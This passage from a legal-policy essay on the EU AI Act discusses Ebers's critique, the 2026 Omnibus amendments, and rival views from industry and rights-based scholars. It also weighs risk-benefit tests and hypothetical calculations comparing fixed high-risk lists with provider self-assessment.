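Ebers proposes that the Commission analyse where the Act and other EU laws conflict, then issue guidelines on which rule takes precedence and which authority leads. He admits that this will not be enough, because many of the conflicts lie in the laws themselves and only new legislation can remove them. This is a large exception to his claim that the Act contains the tools needed to repair it.

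The EU has changed the law more here than anywhere else. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit particular duties under the AI Act where a product law already gives equal or better protection. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on combining the risk and quality management required by the Act with that required by product laws. For machinery, the EU went further and moved the AI requirements into the machinery law.

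Medical devices stay under both laws, so Ebers's question about the accurate but opaque tumour detector remains open. The Commission could use the new Article 2(13) to let the medical device rules prevail on transparency, but only if they protect patients at least as well as the AI Act does. It would have to decide whether a rule that accepts opacity in return for better detection meets that standard, and the provision gives no method for deciding.

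In another amendment, the legislators came close to conceding one of Ebers's points. They found that the old definition of a safety component could extend the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". Under the new rules, software that only makes a product more efficient or convenient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that stops lift doors closing on passengers would count as a safety component, but one that shortens the wait for a lift normally would not.

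The Omnibus also reduces the overlap between authorities. The AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of many systems that are built on a general-purpose model by the same company that developed the model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. In a recital on the platforms, the legislators ask authorities to take account of earlier fines for the same conduct. For other systems, member states can still divide supervision among several bodies.

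### Does the Omnibus make the Act more risk-based?

The European Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and said they kept the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave the EU more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems.

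The two judgements are compatible, because Parliament praises the structure that Raposo objects to. Raposo is largely right about Annex III systems, since the same uses lead to nearly the same requirements, which now apply sixteen months later. Providers who claim the Article 6(3) exemption must still document their assessment and register the system, though the registration form is now two items shorter. For AI in products, "cosmetic" is too harsh, because the definition of a safety component is now narrower and machinery is treated differently.

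Some of the relief depends more on a company's size than on the risk its system poses. The Omnibus extends simplified documentation to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the legal definition of a small or medium-sized business. It also extends simplified quality management, previously reserved for microenterprises, to small and medium-sized businesses that have no partner or linked companies. The legislators kept the required level of protection, so these changes reduce paperwork more than safety. But Ebers asked for burdens that match a system's risk rather than its maker's size, and a start-up's recruitment tool can discriminate as badly as a multinational's.

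The postponement causes a sharper mismatch. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private recruiter's CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale without meeting the requirements, while an identical tool launched in January 2028 must meet them. The exemption was in the original Act, but the Omnibus gave companies another sixteen months to qualify for it.

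The new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, is better tailored to risk. It applies to a provider if the system is meant to produce such material, or if this is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A general image generator with effective safeguards therefore stays legal. The legislators justified the ban by citing the spread of "nudification" apps and the serious harm to victims. They gave no figures, but this is still more explanation than Ebers found for the original prohibitions. They had to pass the ban themselves because none of the Commission powers Ebers lists includes amending Article 5.

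Ebers's claim that the Act can be fixed with tools it already contains holds best for the compute threshold and the loosely worded requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It does not hold for an independent benefit test or for products outside the eight areas. The EU has made most of its substantial changes through the legislature.

### Advice to other countries

Ebers ends by advising other countries not to copy the Act. EU policymakers hoped for a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread abroad, as the EU's data protection law did. Ebers thinks this unlikely for AI. Data protection deals with one main problem, whereas AI raises many loosely connected ones, in areas from medical devices to credit scoring, and governments disagree about which to regulate. Governments also interpret shared principles differently. All the G20 countries endorse fairness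 in AI, but the EU moved to ban facial recognition technologies while China permits ethnic recognition in the name of public order. The Act also relies on so much other EU law on product safety, discrimination and data protection that it would make little sense on its own.

Ebers also thinks it would be unwise for other countries to copy the Act. AI affects countries differently, and if the Act has bad effects, countries that copy it will reproduce them. When laws vary, governments can learn from one another's mistakes. The postponement of the high-risk duties strengthens this argument, because there will be no experience of those duties to learn from until December 2027.

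Ebers also advises foreign lawmakers to avoid the faults he considers repairable in Europe. These positions are consistent because the EU has to work with its existing text, while a country drafting a new law can include a benefit test or better categories from the start.

The advice matters most for fundamental rights, the one objection for which Ebers offers the EU no remedy. The EU relied on market law because its powers are limited. Most other countries do not have those limits, and Ebers thinks they can and should protect fundamental rights by other means.

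## How others have responded, and where they disagree

Ebers's allies and critics mostly discuss the Act rather than his argument. The trade association that commissioned his study names him and relies on his work, and one legal scholar, Tobias Mahler, cites him in passing. The others discussed here address the same questions independently. Ebers appears not to have replied to any of them in print.

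### Industry's half of the argument

CCIA Europe presented the study as proof that the Act would cause legal uncertainty, overregulation and unjustified compliance costs. Its most specific request was for the codes of practice to specify which systemic risks providers of general-purpose models must assess and reduce. That is reasonable, since a company cannot test for a harm that nobody has described. It is also not a request for weaker protection, because the codes could specify many risks.

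*Balancing AI Innovation and Regulation*, published on the association's policy site, the Disruptive Competition Project, makes a broader case. It cites Ebers throughout and calls for a full risk-benefit analysis and clearer rules on which authority takes the lead. Its best argument is that excessive caution about AI medical devices will delay or block products that could save many lives. A patient whose tumour is missed because the hospital could not yet buy a detector is as badly off as one whose detector failed, but only the failure will appear in an incident report.

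The article gives no figures and names no device that the Act has held up. Both industry texts also leave out the parts of Ebers's argument that would cost companies money. Neither mentions the care robots and wellness apps that he thinks the Act regulates too little, or his doubt that a market law can protect fundamental rights. Some of the association's members might face more requirements if the Commission followed Ebers's argument consistently.

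### Were the categories ever meant to measure risk?

Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo, asks what the label "risk-based" is for. In his chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, he reports Ebers's view that the Act fails to weigh benefits against harms, but neither defends nor attacks that view.

Mahler distinguishes risk regulation, which tries to reduce a risk, from risk-based regulation, which tries to keep the burden of the rules in proportion to the perceived risk. He illustrates the difference with road vehicles. A legislator could call military tanks an "unacceptable risk" and ban civilians from driving them, call cars "high-risk" and require registration and safety checks, and put electric scooters and bicycles in two lower classes. Traffic law already treats these vehicles differently,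 so the labels would change very little except to make the law easier to explain. Road safety would still depend on the rules attached to each label.

Mahler says the AI Act's pyramid works in much the same way. The Act and its annexes use the word "risk" 776 times, but the legal text draws only two distinctions by level of risk. It separates high-risk systems from all other systems, and general-purpose models with systemic risk from all other general-purpose models. The Act has no formal categories of "unacceptable", "limited" or "minimal" risk, and Article 5 simply prohibits certain practices.

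The word "risk" has different meanings in different articles of the Act. A CV-sorting tool can be high-risk under Article 6 because of its use. Its provider must then reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level under Article 9. After the tool goes on sale, an authority can still find under Article 79 that it "presents a risk" and intervene. Mahler calls this a "risk-regulatory cacophony" and suggests that a neutral name such as "Category A systems" would have caused less confusion.

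Mahler agrees with Ebers that the evidence is missing. The Commission said that risk scenarios had informed its choice of high-risk uses, but Mahler found no tables or estimates of probability and severity that a structured risk assessment would contain. He concludes that the categories resulted from political negotiation. He considers this a legitimate way to make law, but objects that the "high-risk" label implies a more scientific basis. Renaming the class would resolve his objection but not that of Ebers, who objects to the lack of evidence itself.

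Mahler's reading weakens Ebers's objection that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the banned practices. If Article 5 lists practices the legislators considered incompatible with European values, rather than the top of a measured scale of risk, they did not need statistics to justify it, just as a parliament doesn't need them to outlaw blackmail. The high-risk class, however, brings expensive duties, which the legislators justify in Recital 26 by the intensity and scope of the risk. They therefore owe the people who bear those duties some evidence, whatever they call the class.

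### Rights before risk

Some critics think risk is the wrong place to start, so better evidence would not help much. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, by Leufer, Hidvegi and Alessia Zornetta, compares the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Leufer works for the digital rights organisation Access Now, and Hidvegi used to. The three regard the GDPR as rights-based and argue that by moving away from that model, the EU has made the Act less able to protect human rights.

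The difference matters most to people harmed by an AI system. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for the data it holds about them whether or not the processing is risky. The AI Act protects people mainly through duties on companies, and most of those duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. People harmed by a system outside that class can turn to data protection or discrimination law, but the AI Act itself offers them little.

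Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, trace this weakness to the way the Commission designed the law. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission recommended a risk-based approach, together with a precautionary one for AI that threatened substantial harm. Yeung was a member of the group and Smuha coordinated its work until that July, so both helped to produce this advice. In its 2020 White Paper the Commission adopted the risk-based approach but ignored the precautionary one. It also proposed checking AI systems before sale, as the EU does with toys, radio equipment and fertilisers.

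Smuha and Yeung object that an AI system is often part of a larger arrangement of people and institutions. For example, a program that scores benefit claims for possible fraud may be as accurate as its maker promises and still do harm, because hurried officials treat a high score as a verdict and claimants have no practical way to contest it. Inspecting the program alone would not reveal this harm.

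Smuha and Yeung also disagree with Ebers about the Article 6(3) exemption. Ebers objects to the burden on the makers of harmless tools, while they object that the exemption weakens protection that was already limited, because it lets providers judge their own systems. Both objections can be right, since the same form can waste an honest company's time and let a careless one avoid the requirements altogether. But they call for opposite changes, and none of Ebers's eight objections concerns self-certification.

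A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a milder version of the rights argument, calling the risk management duty "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Its purpose is to understand the Act on those terms, not to dismiss it. The post also points out that few of the organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. Those that must are mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

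The EU could have combined a risk-based approach with individual rights. Mahler points to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that combines risk management with remedies and procedural safeguards for individuals. Ebers would probably not object to that combination, since he thinks risk-based regulation usually needs other rules alongside it. But most of his proposals concern the duties of providers, while the rights-first critics want stronger claims for the people affected.

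### How much risk is acceptable?

Ebers's complaint that the Act has no general test of benefits depends partly on how one reads Article 9, the risk management duty. The risk that remains after a provider's measures must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define "acceptable". If providers may consider a system's usefulness when making that judgment, the Act is closer to Ebers's standard than he allows.

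The drafting history supports both sides. Before Ebers wrote, Fraser and Bello y Villarino examined the Commission's original text in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). That text required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", language the Commission had taken from the EU's medical device rules. The Commission left out a sentence from those rules saying that a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

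A strict reading has already caused problems with medical devices. After the Commission objected to an international standard that allowed manufacturers to consider costs, the standards body clarified that they could not do so in Europe. The organisations that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that an impossible standard encourages companies to hide their reasoning. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have had providers judge risks "reasonably" and weigh safety measures against a system's potential benefits.

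The final Act partly reflects their position. The legislators dropped "as far as possible" from the rule on acceptable risk and limited the search for risks to those that are known or reasonably foreseeable. But they did not adopt Parliament's wording on reasonable judgement or its reference to benefits, and they required providers to remove or reduce risks by design "as far as technically feasible". Ebers's supporters could argue that the legislators had the option of a benefit test and declined it. Critics could reply that the legislators also abandoned the strict standard, and that Article 1 lists support for innovation among the Act's purposes.

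Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), views the Act more generously than Ebers does, though he isn't replying to him. He interprets Article 9 using a principle from safety engineering, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. It must spend €5,000 on extra testing if that would stop a hiring tool from rejecting fifty qualified people a year, but it need not spend €5 million to prevent one harmless formatting error. The standard also tightens as techniques improve, so a bias that no known technique can remove may be acceptable only until someone finds one that works.

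This is a sensible way to apply a vague word, but Teichmann presents it as more settled than it is. Something can be technically feasible but very expensive, so the text does not obviously contain a limit based on cost. His article is also unreliable on details. For example, it places the transparency duties in Article 52, but they are in Article 50 of the published Act.

Even if Teichmann is right, his principle only compares the drawbacks of a safeguard with the risk it removes, while Ebers wants to compare the risk of a whole system with the good it does. The two comparisons sometimes give the same result. Replacing the opaque tumour detector with the interpretable one would mean missing seven more tumours in every hundred. A missed tumour is itself a risk to health, which Article 9 already requires the provider to consider, so this case needs no separate benefit test. But Ebers's objection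 still holds for an exam-marking system that saves teachers time, because lost time is not a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Ebers's criticism also holds for classification, because no interpretation of "acceptable" can move a system into or out of the high-risk class. The provider, who profits from the sale, is also the one who first decides what risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised this problem and wanted regulators to give guidance and the people affected to have a say. Without these, a more flexible Article 9 would give companies more of the discretion that worries Smuha and Yeung.

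### Weighing what cannot be ranked

Two of Ebers's objections are in tension. He doubts that anyone can rank violations of fundamental rights, yet he wants regulators to weigh risks against benefits. Weighing is more demanding than ranking, because a regulator must judge how much of a benefit would make up for a harm, not just which of two harms is worse.

Suppose a recruitment program saves employers €2 million a year and wrongly screens out 40 disabled applicants. An analysis of net benefit has to assign a monetary value to each wrongful rejection. At €10,000 each, the savings far exceed the harm, but at €60,000 the harm exceeds the savings. If rights violations can't be measured on a common scale, neither value is meaningful, and the result depends on who chose it.

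Ebers could keep risk-benefit analysis for physical safety and protect rights by other means. That would be consistent and would work for medical devices and machinery. But it would make his proposal much narrower, because many of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and asylum, are there largely because they can harm people's rights.

A better approach is to weigh harms and benefits as courts do, rather than in money. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a law to limit most rights, but only if the limit is necessary and serves a general interest or protects the rights of others. A judge applying this test to the recruitment program would first ask whether a version that treated disabled applicants fairly could do the same job. If so, the savings would not excuse the harm, however large the savings were. The judge would also ask whose interest the savings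 served, because an employer's lower costs count for less than a patient's earlier diagnosis.

Even when the severity of violations is hard to measure or rank, their probability and the number of people affected are still worth measuring. If one version of the program wrongly excludes 40 people and another excludes only 4 of the same 40, the second is better, however bad exclusion is.

So risk-benefit analysis can help with rights, but only if necessity comes first and some trade-offs are ruled out altogether. The efficiency approach that Ebers takes as the Act's aim is different, because under it a large enough gain can justify any harm. He therefore cannot keep both his point about rights and the pure form of that approach.

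### A fixed list or case-by-case assessment?

Ebers would rather classify systems case by case than by a list of uses. Whether that is better depends on how often assessors make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes cause.

In a hypothetical set of 100 systems whose uses are on the list, 20 are dangerous. A fixed list with no exemption makes all 100 comply, 80 of them needlessly. If providers assess their own systems instead, they might correctly clear the 80 harmless ones but also clear 5 of the 20 dangerous ones. Leaving aside the cost of the assessments, the fixed list is better if compliance would have prevented more harm from those 5 systems than it costs for the 80 harmless ones. The preventable harm per missed system must therefore average more than 16 times the cost of one compliance (80 ÷ 5). If full compliance costs €100,000 per system, the break-even point is €1.6 million of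 preventable harm per missed system.

The answer depends on how many dangerous systems providers miss. If they miss only one, the multiple rises to 80 and self-assessment looks attractive, but if they miss 10, it falls to 8. An AI system that wrongly rejects asylum claims or fails exam candidates could do that much damage quickly, while a faulty tool for sorting office documents probably could not. The same classification method therefore may not suit every area of Annex III.

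This comparison flatters the list, because it leaves out the dangerous systems that the list does not mention, such as Ebers's care robots. Add 8 of those, and suppose that providers everywhere would fail to recognise a quarter of the dangerous systems they make:

| Method | Needless compliances | Dangerous listed systems missed | Dangerous unlisted systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 80 | 0 | 8 |
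| Self-assessment for listed uses only | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Self-assessment by every provider | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Assessment by every provider now misses fewer dangerous systems than the fixed list, 7 instead of 8, and also leads to fewer needless compliances. But the makers of spam filters and computer games must do assessments too. If there were 10,000 providers and each assessment cost 1% of full compliance, the assessments would cost as much as 100 needless compliances. Universal assessment would then be worth it only if the harm from a missed system were more than 20 times the cost of a needless compliance.

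The Act uses a list with a narrow exemption, which is closest to the middle row, so it can miss dangerous systems both on and off the list. This supports Ebers's complaint about the gaps as well as Smuha and Yeung's complaint about the exemption.

*AI Risk Assessment* (2024), by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, proposes a more disciplined form of assessment that might reduce errors. It borrows from the way climate scientists analyse risk and would apply the Act's categories to specific scenarios instead of broad fields of use. An assessor would look at the source of the danger, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and what anyone can do in response. A chatbot that discusses medication would score differently in a hospital with a pharmacist on duty than in the home of a confused patient living alone. This fits Ebers's wish for case-by-case classification well, but it is demanding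 for the assessor and still leaves many judgements that a provider could skew to get a low score.

The least certain part of the argument is how providers will behave. The best available evidence comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in areas including asylum, education and employment. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that the Act's broad definitions of AI systems and high-risk AI could open loopholes in the protection of fundamental rights. This is a reason to doubt that self-assessment will catch everything. However, interviews are not designed to measure how often self-assessment goes wrong, and the high-risk duties did not yet bind the interviewees.

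Once the duties apply in December 2027, authorities could measure how many of the systems registered as exempt are dangerous. An authority could pick 200 of these systems at random and examine them itself. Finding 2 dangerous systems would support Ebers's preference for individual assessment, while finding 40 would be a strong argument for a strict list.
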